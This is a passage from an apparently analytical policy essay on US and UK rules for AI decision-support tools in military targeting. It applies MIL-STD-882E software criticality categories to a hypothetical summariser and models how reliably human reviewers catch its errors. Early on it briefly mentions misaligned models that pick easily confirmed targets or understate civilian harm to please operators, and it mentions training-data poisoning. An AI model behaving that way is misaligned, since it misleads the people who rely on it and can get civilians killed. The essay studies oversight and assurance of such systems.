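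The memo divides the technical risks into sabotage and misalignment. In sabotage, an enemy might corrupt a model's training data or feed it false sensor readings. A misaligned model might learn to select targets that are easy to confirm over targets that matter, or give an optimistic estimate of civilian harm because that suits the operator. Researchers have seen these failures in experiments, and the memo claims only that they could plausibly affect military systems. The known problem at Minab was an old database entry that nobody had corrected. The memo mentions this only in passing, as "outdated data".

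They make four recommendations:

1. Update Directive 3000.09 to include human oversight of decision support. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle, the system would keep logs and readable reasoning, and lawyers would review it as a "means or method of warfare".
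2. Pay for research on reliability and security, including more testing of AI that contributes to use-of-force decisions and trials in realistic simulated conditions.
3. Write acquisition standards, so that the Pentagon buys only systems that resist manipulation and follow their operators' intent.
4. Train operators, commanders and technical staff in how these systems fail.

The second and third recommendations come closest to safety assurance, because they would produce evidence about the system before anyone relies on it. The first would bring advisory tools under the directive mainly by adding duties for people. It would be hard to review 1,000 targets a day carefully at every stage without much larger staffs, and a named officer can be accountable for a strike without having any way to detect the error behind it. Readable reasoning might help a reviewer who has time to read it, but it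 would help less with omissions, since a message the model missed may not appear in its reasoning.

Tan prefers a smaller change to the directive. In July 2026 he argued in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, that its definitions should be updated rather than overhauled. Clearer definitions would help with the rocket launcher, where the answer depends on who selected the target. They would do little for the summariser, because the last exclusion removes it from the directive however "autonomous" is defined. To cover the summariser, the Pentagon would have to change that exclusion or write a separate rule.

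Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that its drafters made it adaptable to new technologies. He was not very worried about a revision because he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. That trust has a practical basis for weapons, since a crew usually notices when a missile misses, but an intelligence staff may never find out that a summary was wrong.

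### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy organisation, that guidance included a framework that banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing their risks. EPIC objects that the new memorandum contains no such framework. The loss matters for advisory tools because the old framework classified AI by what agencies used it for, with tests such as whether an output was the "principal basis" of a decision,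 regardless of whether the software was part of a weapon.

The assurance pillar of NSPM-11 applies to "all AI technologies adopted" by the military and intelligence agencies, which includes the summariser. Agencies must assure that these technologies are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must rigorously test, evaluate, validate and verify them. On paper, this duty is broader than any in Directive 3000.09.

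However, the memorandum uses "assurance" differently from a safety engineer. Much of the pillar concerns dependence on suppliers. Contracts must ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, and the memorandum leaves the requirements to the agencies. The agencies don't have to work out who could die if the system fails, or test more when the consequences would be worse. An agency could require a summariser to run without interruption and produce readable English, and show that it does both, without knowing how often it merges two people into one.

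NSPM-11 gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The stated aim is the deliberate adoption of "AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That phrase could cover decision support, but the order does not require the Pentagon to include it. By the same date, the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office had to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 30 more days to produce standard testing methods. The policy and testing methods could matter more than the directive for a tool outside the weapons rules.

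Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested that the Pentagon might use the update to relax its requirements for non-lethal or lower-risk autonomy while keeping a human in the loop for lethal systems. Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and what capacity the Pentagon had assigned to limit and respond to civilian harm that such systems might cause. He requested answers by 26 June and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS that month.

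The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version of the directive by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether it met its September deadline or whether an update would cover decision support. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's plans for a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed weapons and does not mention a revised directive. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no revision exists, because the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April without telling the public, and NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex.

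### Rules that cover more than weapons

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the defense secretary adopted in 2020, come closest to requiring safety assurance for a summariser. Under the "Reliable" principle, AI capabilities must have explicit, well-defined uses, and their safety, security and effectiveness must be tested and assured within those uses for as long as the military keeps them. The principles apply to the department's AI in general. Directive 3000.09 repeats them and makes them binding for weapons, but they apply to a summariser only through memoranda, including the 2021 memo on responsible AI that Czyz described as lacking the force of an instruction.

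The office that helps the rest of the department follow that guidance is also small. KJZZ reports that the Responsible AI Division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. The Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Six of the ten project officials the auditors surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Without a binding rule, project teams can evidently still find risks, but they may not have to do much about them.

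The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 applies to choosing targets, whatever tools the staff use. Its text is not public, but the Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* carries Bloomberg's account of it. A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also proposes using AI to corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms, which works only if the platforms observed the target separately.

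The doctrine holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for obeying the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that AI has influenced, but does not supply them. An officer who follows the doctrine must use the summariser's paragraph carefully, but nothing in the published account requires anyone to measure how often such paragraphs are wrong.

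Congress took another approach in section 1533 of the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets defense policy. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the section gave the defense secretary until June 2026 to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models. The team must write a department-wide framework for assessing models. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the framework covers models the Pentagon already uses and includes guidelines for buying future ones. Lawfare reports that it must also cover testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles.

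Section 1533 avoids the problem of defining a weapon because it applies to models, and a language model counts as one whether it writes travel orders or target summaries. But a model's error rate depends on the task. Claude might summarise English news reports very well and translated phone calls between people with similar names much less well, and one general score would not show that difference. Safety assurance needs evidence for a stated purpose and setting, so the value of section 1533 will depend on whether the team tests models in particular uses. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to spend more on testing AI in use-of-force decisions before the framework is complete.

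Section 6602 of the same law requires each intelligence agency to track qualities of the AI it buys or builds, including efficacy, safety and trustworthiness. Section 6603 requires risk-based testing standards for common uses. These sections could cover the summariser if an intelligence agency ran it, but not if an operations staff did.

Bills for fiscal year 2027 would go further. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to write the directive's review process into law, require systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and create a repository for failures and near misses. According to NOTUS, the Senate text would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment. Because decision-support tools are used for planning, this provision would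 apply to them in a way the directive's main rules do not. It would regulate the people who use the tools, though, and NOTUS notes that the text does not explain what the human judgment would look like. The House committee's version mostly tells the Pentagon to update the directive. Liang expected the Senate provisions to face an uncertain path through Congress.

### Article 36 and the meaning of "means or method of warfare"

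Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" that a party studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The party must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the services buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system.

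Missiles undisputedly need a review, but there is disagreement about software that gives staff information or advice. On a narrow reading, "means" refers to weapons and the equipment that delivers them, and "method" to ways of using them. Reviewers look for features that would make a weapon unlawful, such as an inability to hit a particular target or effects that cause needless suffering. On this reading, a program that writes text has no such features, and staff may also use it for tasks such as summarising supply contracts. If everything that influences an attack needed a review, lawyers would also have to examine maps, weather forecasts and staff courses. The September memo on counter-drone systems, which treats sensors lightly, fits this reading.

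Supporters of a broader reading can argue that the treaty's drafters put "means or method of warfare" after "weapon", so the phrase should cover something that "weapon" does not. An armed force that lets software draw up and rank a thousand targets a day has changed how it fights, and "method" is an ordinary word for that. Legal advice on each strike does not fully replace a review before adoption, because the adviser sees the finished package, while a review could find that a tool routinely drops the messages that contradict its conclusion. Rosen and Anderson-Samways take this side when they call for mandatory reviews of decision support.

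The broad reading is convincing for software that generates or ranks targets, since its output has no other use. It is less convincing for a general summariser, which becomes part of a method of warfare only when staff routinely choose targets from its summaries. A sensible review would therefore examine that practice together with the software.

Even a compulsory review would not be safety assurance, because it would produce an opinion on whether the law permits the tool's use. But commanders have a legal duty to do what is feasible to verify that their targets are military, and a lawyer can't judge whether using a summariser is compatible with that duty without knowing how often it names the wrong person. Reviews could therefore lead lawyers to ask for error rates, even though Article 36 doesn't specify any. States carry out the reviews themselves and don't have to publish them, so outsiders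 would seldom know what evidence the lawyers had seen.

### The British approach

The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol, so Article 36 binds it. Its defence ministry also published a general AI policy, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), in November 2024. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, compares the policies of Australia's allies. It gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and the American standard as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

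The American phrase concerns the use of force and comes from a directive about weapons. The British policy covers AI throughout defence, so it would still apply to an officer's summariser if the tool were called "decision support". How much that helps depends on the word "appropriate", which is no more exact in Britain than in America, and human oversight is different from evidence about the tool. Still, a general policy is more useful because officials have to discuss how much oversight a summariser needs, not only whether it is a weapon.

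The table lists the rules discussed here and their effect on a tool like the summariser.

| Rule | Does it cover advisory tools? | What it then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Only if the tool is part of a weapon system | Realistic testing, safety engineering, auditable data sources and monitoring; senior review if the system selects its own targets |
| Pentagon AI ethical principles and responsible AI memo | Yes | Testing and assurance within defined uses, but without the force of an instruction |
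| NSPM-11 | Yes, as part of all AI that national security agencies adopt | Testing for reliability and security; no requirement to scale it to possible deaths |
| Joint targeting doctrine (April 2026) | It covers the staff's work and not the software | Commanders' responsibility and caution about over-reliance on AI |
| Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act | Yes, as AI models | Assessment under a standard framework |
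| Sections 6602 and 6603 of the same act | If an intelligence agency uses the tool | Tracking of safety and performance; testing standards based on risk |
| Senate committee text for the 2027 act (a bill) | Yes, when the military plans attacks with it | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Disputed | Review of whether the law permits its use |
| JSP 936 (United Kingdom) | Yes | Appropriate human oversight |

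## How military safety standards classify software that only informs

Weapon makers who come under Directive 3000.09 have to follow MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's system safety standard, but the standard covers hazards in any system, product or piece of infrastructure, from design to disposal. It applies to software, including commercial software and the data a program needs to compute. A programme office therefore couldn't exclude a language model just because it is a commercial product or consists mostly of numbers rather than code. If the office applied the standard to the summariser in the invented case, its engineers would have to work out how dangerous a program can be when it only informs someone.

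### From a hazard to an amount of work

The standard normally grades a risk by severity and probability. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable one person, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could leave someone with a permanent partial disability or hospitalize three people. Injuries that cause missed workdays are marginal, and lesser ones are negligible. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million.

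This method doesn't suit software. Engineers can learn how often a pump fails from the record of earlier pumps, but a program usually does one job in one system and has no such record. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has. Smith's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a conference briefing on what was then the new edition, breaks the procedure into four steps:

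1. Engineers start with an identified hazard and assess the risk it creates, including the severity of the possible mishap.
2. They place the software in one of five software control categories, according to how much control or influence it has over that hazard.
3. They look up the severity and the category in a matrix, which gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5. The index fixes the level of rigor, meaning the analysis and testing they have to do.
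4. They check whether the team did that work. If it did, they use the results to reassess the hazard. If it did not, they record the gap as a risk.

For the summariser, the hazard is the false paragraph, and the severity is catastrophic. The matrix contains these indices:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
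| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A lower index means more safety work. Index 5 requires none. At index 4, engineers only have to test the software for safety. At index 3, they test it in depth and also analyse its requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

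A team that skips the work has to record the software's contribution to the risk as low at index 4, medium at index 3, serious at index 2 and high at index 1. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal risk assessment for an official with the authority to accept the risk. A user representative must agree before the official accepts a serious or high risk.

### The five categories in plain words

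Category 1 is software that controls dangerous equipment by itself when nobody could detect a fault and intervene in time to prevent harm. Software that fires a gun at incoming missiles too quickly for the crew to intervene would belong here.

Category 2 includes software that controls dangerous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to prevent a mishap. It also includes software that only displays information, if an operator must immediately take a predetermined action to prevent or control a mishap. Suppose a missile is in flight and a screen warns the crew that children have walked into the impact area. The crew can divert the missile, but if the program misses the children or shows them ten seconds late, the children die. The standard puts such a screen in the same category as software that moves machinery, so it evidently doesn't treat a program as harmless just because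 a person has to act on its output.

Category 3 covers commands that a person or another system must complete. It also covers "information of a safety-critical nature used to make critical decisions", which comes close to describing the summariser's paragraph. In both cases the system must have independent safeguards for each hazardous condition, so that one failure does not cause a mishap.

Category 4, "influential", covers software that gives an operator safety-related information for making decisions but does not require anyone to act to avoid a mishap. A program that suggests roads for a supply convoy might fit, since a convoy that ignores the suggestion is no worse off.

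Category 5 covers software that has no control over hazardous equipment and neither provides nor carries safety-significant information. A payroll program qualifies, but a translation model that passes intercepts to a targeting staff does not, even though it adds no judgement of its own. Safety engineers have to assess the software as "Not Safety" before its developers can skip the safety work, so an office can't put its own tool in category 5 by calling it an office aid.

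Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard applies only to marginal and negligible harm, so on a strict reading it can't include information that might get someone killed. Yet the matrix gives category 4 an index for catastrophic harm. An engineer who follows the definitions would put any target summary in category 3 or higher, while one who relies on the matrix could accept category 4, which requires less work.

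### One summary in three settings

Suppose the same model writes the same false paragraph for three different staffs.

The first staff has two weeks to build a file on the missile commander. Its analysts use the summary only to choose which intercepts to read first, then read the originals and compare them with earlier surveillance. Without the summary they would reach the same conclusion more slowly, and no one would die if they ignored it. On the lenient reading this is category 4, which gives index 3. The developers would have to analyse the requirements, which should include keeping people with the same surname apart in summaries, and the architecture, including what happens when there are more messages than the model can read at once. They would then test the software in depth, for instance by planting pairs of men with the same surname in old intercepts.

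The second staff relies on the summary to identify the house, but has other ways to discover a mistake. A linguist reads the original calls without seeing the summary, an informant in the town knows the commander, and a drone camera can show his face clearly enough to recognise. Any one of these could expose the error on its own. This is category 3, with index 2, so the developers must also analyse the design. They might find that the program summarises the messages in batches and merges the two men into one when it combines the summaries.

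The third staff has no other source and four minutes before the commander is due to leave. Category 2 fits this case most closely, with index 1. That index adds an analysis of the code, and the standard also gives it to software that fires a weapon by itself.

| Setting | Category | Index | Work required | Risk to record if nobody does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, and analysts read the originals | 4 | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
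| Summary identifies the house, with several independent checks | 3 | 2 | The same, plus analysis of the design | Serious |
| Four minutes and no other source | 2 | 1 | The same, plus analysis of the design and code | High |

The category 2 placement is open to challenge because that part of the definition covers displays that prompt someone to prevent a mishap, as with the children in the impact area. An officer who acts on the false paragraph causes a mishap instead. But category 3 requires independent safeguards that this staff doesn't have, and category 4 is for less important information, so a cautious engineer would choose category 2 as the stricter option. The same problem arises if a staff has plenty of time but no second source.

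The original invented case belongs nearer to category 2, although the officer seemed to have the safeguards of category 3. Neither the drone feed nor the legal adviser could have helped the officer tell the two men apart, so neither was an independent safeguard against this hazard.

Category 4 also depends on what happens if staff do nothing. When an officer has to approve each strike, doing nothing is safe. If a plan goes ahead with every target on a list unless someone removes it, a person has to act to prevent the mishap, and category 4 no longer fits. A staff that handles 1,000 targets a day could end up with the second arrangement without changing any software.

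"Decision support" accurately describes the summariser in all three settings. Software that only informs usually requires a lower level of rigor than software that controls a weapon, but only category 5 software is exempt from safety assurance, and a summariser that names a target can't be in category 5.

The standard also ranks ways of reducing a risk. The best is to remove the hazard, for example by not letting the model name people at all. The second is a design change that makes the harm less likely or less severe. The third is an engineered feature, such as a block on any target entry that doesn't link to two original messages. The fourth is a warning, such as a flag when two people in the material share a name. The last is procedures and training, such as an order telling officers to read summaries carefully. Engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when the harm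 could be catastrophic or critical.

### Editions, contracts and mishaps

The classification has been the same since 2012. Hales's list of what Change 1 altered in September 2023 includes neither the software categories nor the definition of a mishap. Besides defining civilian harm, the change requires programmes to identify civilian-harm requirements, write them into the system's specifications and pass them on to suppliers.

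Change 1 is still the current version, but a Pentagon working group has been looking for a successor. It first looked for a replacement from outside government and found 31 possibilities. According to Hales, only one was a serious candidate, and the group rejected it partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and too little guidance on analysing hardware, software and people together. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that the group had by then identified 62 gaps in the current text. A new edition, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended keeping and revising the standard and a senior council agreed. The slides don't list the gaps, so it is unclear whether any of them concern language models or advisory software.

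The standard binds contractors only through a contract. If a contract names the standard without specifying any tasks, its definitions and general requirements still become mandatory, including the five categories and the matrix. Naming it would therefore be enough to make a supplier classify its summariser. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that an internal Pentagon instruction on engineering defence systems also directs each programme's lead systems engineer to apply the standard's method to hazards from the system. The paper lists AI tools for targeting among the ways engineers can help protect civilians, but doesn't connect those tools to the software categories.

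These rules work best when a programme office develops a system and has a systems engineer. A headquarters that buys access to a commercial model may not have one. ExecutiveGov reports that a Pentagon software instruction of September 2026 directs programmes to use commercial solutions openings and other transaction authorities by default. The first invites companies to offer existing or new commercial products, and the second allows agreements outside much of ordinary procurement law. Officials can still write the safety standard into such an agreement if they think to include it.

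The definition of "mishap" could also give a programme office grounds to avoid classifying the software. The killing of the man with the wrong surname seems to meet that definition, but the standard adds a sentence extending the term to environmental damage "from planned events". The office could argue that the drafters would not have needed that sentence if harm from planned events already counted, and that a strike is a planned event. If its engineers accepted the argument, they would have no mishap, and therefore no hazard to start the four steps with, so the software would never receive a category.

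A better reading is that the strike was planned but this man's death was not, just as a surgeon may plan an operation but not the removal of the wrong kidney. Kapusta and colleagues avoid the question in their proposed AI framework by redefining a mishap as any event that results in harm, and harm as any undesirable effect on people, property, the environment, society or the mission. A mistaken strike is then a mishap whatever the officer intended. However, the framework does not bind programme offices. A deliberately unlawful strike is not a mishap under the standard, because the person who orders it intends the deaths, and it falls under the law of war instead.

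### What engineers can inspect in a language model

The work at each index assumes that a program has written requirements, an architecture, a design and code, and that reading them shows what the program will do. Much of this still applies to the software around a language model. Engineers can inspect the code that collects the intercepts, the model's instructions for summarising them, and the screen that shows the result. They can also check whether a summary keeps links to its sources.

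The model consists of billions of weights that training produced. None of them is a rule for when to treat two people as one, so a reviewer could not find the fault by reading every weight. Kapusta and colleagues write that modern models often behave as "black boxes", that small changes in the input can greatly change the output, and that usually no formal theory guarantees their behaviour. Testers also can't try every case. The department requires most of this inspection in the setting where the summary has the fewest safeguards.

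Testing can fill part of the gap. A language model has one advantage over ordinary software here, because it does the same kind of task thousands of times and testers can measure how often it fails. To be 95 percent confident that the summariser merges two people into one in fewer than one summary in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 test summaries without such an error, or about 4,700 if one summary had the error. Each test needs a set of intercepts whose correct summary the testers already know, which would be expensive but possible. The result would apply only to the languages, kinds of message and model version tested, so a new version would need a new test.

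If the developers in the four-minute setting did all the testing but couldn't analyse the model's weights, the standard would require them to document the missing analysis as a high risk. A named official would then have to accept that risk formally, with the users' agreement. The classification therefore still covers an opaque model. Formal acceptance puts the decision on record, but it doesn't make the model's paragraph more reliable.

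Under the standard, developers who connect older software to a group of linked systems should also reconsider its category and examine the points where it exchanges information with those systems. A summariser that condensed news for a press office may have been in category 5. If someone connects it to a program that ranks targets, that assessment no longer holds, even if nobody has altered the summariser.

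### The demand for established risk thresholds

MIL-STD-882E requires more safety work when the potential harm is greater, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable number of wrong strikes. An official may accept a high risk if the procedure allows it. Khlaaf and Myers West want decision-support systems to meet limits set in advance by someone other than their developers.

Khlaaf and Myers West start their argument with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, held that experts should measure a technology's risks and that society should decide, through its political institutions, how much risk to tolerate. He suggested that the risks of nuclear power should be no higher than those of routine living, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers could then show that a particular plant stayed below the limit. Khlaaf and Myers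 West argue that no equivalent deliberation has taken place about AI, so AI companies have in practice set the limits themselves and have used the idea of an arms race with China to justify looser ones.

They also object to the evidence that developers offer. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design under particular requirements, not vehicles in general, yet developers use general benchmarks to suggest that a model is fit for intelligence work or targeting. According to the paper, the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was to create a way of evaluating foundation models for defence, also concentrated on general capabilities. It ended with a new office for rapid experimentation and few details about testing.

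They include advisory software in their argument because errors accumulate as one system's output becomes another's input. One of their examples is an Israeli algorithm that used data on nearby phone towers to estimate how many civilians were in an area. It made no allowance for phones switched off or for children without phones. The algorithm only supplied a number, but an estimate that is too low can make an unlawful strike look acceptable.

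The example supports the claim that informing can be as dangerous as controlling. The demand for "established" thresholds is harder to satisfy because none exist for targeting. The paper accepts that setting them can take years or decades, and that people would first have to decide whom they protect and under which body of law. A limit set for a reactor also can't simply carry over to war, where the law permits some incidental civilian deaths. If the demand meant that no staff could use a summariser until a public body had agreed on a figure, armed forces would almost certainly ignore it.

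A narrower version is workable. A ministry could set a limit on false identifications for one use and require evidence that the tool stays below it with the staff and kind of material involved in that use. Ministers or legislators could review the limit, which would preserve part of Starr's division between measuring a risk and accepting it. The standard's matrix could determine how strong the evidence has to be while the argument over a general threshold continues.

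The paper's claim that models can't handle situations outside their training data is too broad, especially for models newer than those of early 2025. The argument holds without it, because a model that handles unfamiliar material well may still have an unknown error rate on a particular staff's intercepts.

### Maps, briefings and analysts' reports

The strongest objection to requiring safety assurance for any information that contributes to a lethal decision is that nobody writes safety cases for maps or memos. Gunners rely on maps, pilots on weather forecasts and generals on briefings, and a mistake in any of these can kill. The principle would require assurance for all of them, and for the email program that delivered the briefing. So either armed forces have always been negligent or the principle is wrong.

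The standard's own text supports the objection. The department's method rates software by the degree of control it "exercises over the hardware". According to Smith, the software section builds partly on NATO guidance for computing systems related to munitions. The section's writers had to consider a display that fails to warn a crew, but probably not a paragraph describing where someone sleeps. Intelligence work also has its own safeguards, such as comparing sources and vetting targets. On this view, a model's summary should pass through the same safeguards as the captain's, and if those aren't good enough, the remedy is better intelligence work.

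The objection is partly right. Requiring a safety case for every input to a decision would be absurd, and good intelligence practice would catch many of a model's mistakes. But the objection assumes that uncertified maps and files have worked well enough, and the outdated database entry for the school in Minab, which was much like a map, suggests otherwise. That error is at least as good a reason to assure the database as to leave the summariser alone.

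Another reply is that AI fails differently from people, as Khlaaf and Myers West stress. Over months, a commander learns that the captain exaggerates or is weak on tribal politics. He can ask her how she knows who lives in that house, and she can say she isn't sure. A wrong map has the same mistake on every copy, so once someone reports it, everybody can correct it. A language model writes a new paragraph each time and may be right about one pair of brothers and wrong about the next. Its explanation of how it reached a conclusion may be as unreliable as the conclusion. The staff therefore have fewer ways of learning when to distrust it.

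A captain who confuses two men affects the few files on her desk. If every headquarters uses the same model and it handles a particular naming custom badly, they may all make the same mistake on the same day, and two staffs that compare notes may take their agreement for confirmation. The captain has also had training and supervision, and someone judged her work before giving her this job. When a program takes over part of that work, an error rate from a realistic trial only partly replaces what the army knew about her.

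The matrix keeps the principle from requiring extensive safety work on every program that informs people. A program that draws maps for a museum has no safety impact. One that shows convoys which roads are open might need only safety testing. The most extensive work is for software whose mistakes can kill and that has few safeguards around it. Engineers would still have to decide many borderline cases, and each assessment would take time, but an office could settle a simple one quickly.

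The objection is therefore a good argument against holding all information to the standard of a fuse, but not against requiring a measured error rate for a tool that staff rely on to identify or locate targets. A three-month trial to measure that rate could still leave analysts working by hand and making their own mistakes. This is a reason to run the trial early, or to limit the tool in the meantime to choosing which messages people read first.

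### AI-written code as "unverified input"

The Pentagon has already taken a strict approach to AI output in software development. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), took effect on 8 September. It changed the default buying methods and aims to modernise software and encourage programmes to reuse it. It also promotes AI as a way to write code faster.

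Under Pentagon procedures, AI-generated code "will be considered unverified input" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Developers must review it for logical errors, subtle bugs and safety implications before adding it to a program, and it goes through the same security testing as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to safety or security. Developers remain fully accountable for the result and must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used.

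The instruction requires a person to check any code that a model writes for the program that displays targets, even if it is only ten lines. But no rule in force clearly requires an officer to treat the same model's paragraph about the missile commander's house as unverified, or to record which version of the model wrote it.

The difference has a practical reason. A reviewer can read the ten lines of code and test whether they work, but to check the paragraph the officer would have to read the several hundred messages behind it, which would use up the time the summary saved. A developer can also undo a bad change to a program. Accountability does not explain the difference, because Pentagon officials hold the user of an AI tool responsible for a strike, just as developers are responsible for their code under the instruction. The department also requires review and testing for code.

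Another provision of the instruction may apply to the summariser. According to Harper, it requires Pentagon components to determine the risks of each "AI-enabled capability" in its particular use, verify before deployment that its performance and the measures against those risks are sufficient, and keep monitoring it. If a summariser counts as such a capability, components would have a binding duty to produce much of the evidence that safety assurance requires. However, Harper describes the provision as part of guidance on developing software, and it's unclear whether it covers a commercial model that a staff simply starts using. It also appears to let components decide what performance is sufficient, so a team might measure how much time analysts save and never count the people the model confuses.

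A targeting staff could adopt the rule for code without checking every sentence. The summariser could mark each statement that names a person or place and link it to its source messages. An analyst would treat only those statements as unverified until she had read the sources. In the hypothetical case, she would have had to open two or three messages about the house, and might have seen that they concerned a different man.

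## How far a human reviewer reduces the risk

An analyst who reads the messages behind a summary acts as a safety barrier, which can stop an error from causing harm. Chemical plant engineers rate barriers by how often they fail when needed, and they rate people on the same scale as valves and switches. An armed force could rate its reviewers the same way, by counting how many of a model's wrong recommendations get past them. Official assurances that a human decides don't include this count. The reviewers' failure rate also matters under the military safety standard, because a tool with independent safeguards around it can go into a less demanding software control category.

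### What review removes

The effect of review on errors is easy to write down:

wrong recommendations acted on = number of recommendations × model error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

The formula assumes that the staff acts on everything the reviewer passes. In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 recommendations a day, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer with independent sources, such as the original intercepts and an informant in the town, catches 80 percent of the errors and lets 10 through. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary catches 30 percent, perhaps the ones with an impossible date or a village in the wrong province, and lets 35 through. The risk reduction factor, which engineers use to compare barriers, is one divided by the share of errors missed.

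| Arrangement | Share of errors missed | Wrong recommendations acted on per day | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 50 | 1 |
| Reviewer sees only the model's summary | 70% | 35 | 1.4 |
| Reviewer has independent sources | 20% | 10 | 5 |

Hegseth's statement that humans make the decisions would be true of both kinds of review. Over 38 days, the length of the campaign in Iran, the difference between them would be 950 wrong recommendations.

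A trial should record both the errors a reviewer misses and the sound recommendations they reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. If the careful reviewer also turned down a tenth of the 950 sound recommendations, the staff would lose 95 valid targets a day, and a commander would soon hear about it. The 10 errors that got through would go unnoticed, at least that day, so reviewers get much quicker feedback on being too strict than on being too lenient.

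Improving the model may not reduce the risk proportionally either. Suppose a new version is wrong only 1 percent of the time, so that it makes 10 errors a day. If the reviewers with independent sources stop checking those sources after weeks of finding nothing, and their catch rate drops from 80 to 30 percent, 7 errors get through. The model makes a fifth as many errors as before, but the number of wrong recommendations acted on falls only from 10 to 7 a day.

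### Why shared evidence makes the failures dependent

Multiplying the model's error rate by the share of errors the reviewer misses works only if that share is measured on errors the model has made. Testers might give an officer a file of raw intercepts, find that he spots mix-ups between people 80 percent of the time, and enter 20 percent in the formula. In operations, however, he reads a paragraph the model has written about one man. The detail that would have alerted him, such as a second address or a different father's name, is missing because the model merged two men. Engineers call this a dependent failure, in which one failure makes the next more likely.

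Specialists in human reliability have formulas that account for dependence between one human step and the next. A poster by the Process Improvement Institute, an industrial safety consultancy, lists five levels of dependence. In the table, P is the share of errors a person would miss if the steps were independent, and the last two columns apply the formulas to 50 errors with P at 20 percent.

| Dependence | Share missed after an earlier failure | With P = 20% | Errors let through |
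|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 20% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19P) ÷ 20 | 24% | 12 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) ÷ 7 | 31% | 16 |
| High | (1 + P) ÷ 2 | 60% | 30 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 50 |

The summary-only reviewer, who misses 70 percent, falls between high and complete dependence. The formulas describe two human actions in a row, so applying them to a model followed by a person is an analogy. Their round coefficients are not measurements of targeting staff. They do show that a reviewer's ability matters little once dependence is high, because under the high-dependence formula even a reviewer who would miss nothing when working independently would miss half the errors.

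Staff can also end up checking the model's conclusion against itself, for instance if an analyst looks the house up in a database where another analyst entered that conclusion last week. Shared expectations have a similar effect. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of confirmation bias, in which operators accept outputs that fit what they already believe. A staff that has spent a month looking for the missile commander will find it easy to believe a paragraph from the model that says where he is.

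### How much credit a plant can claim for its operators

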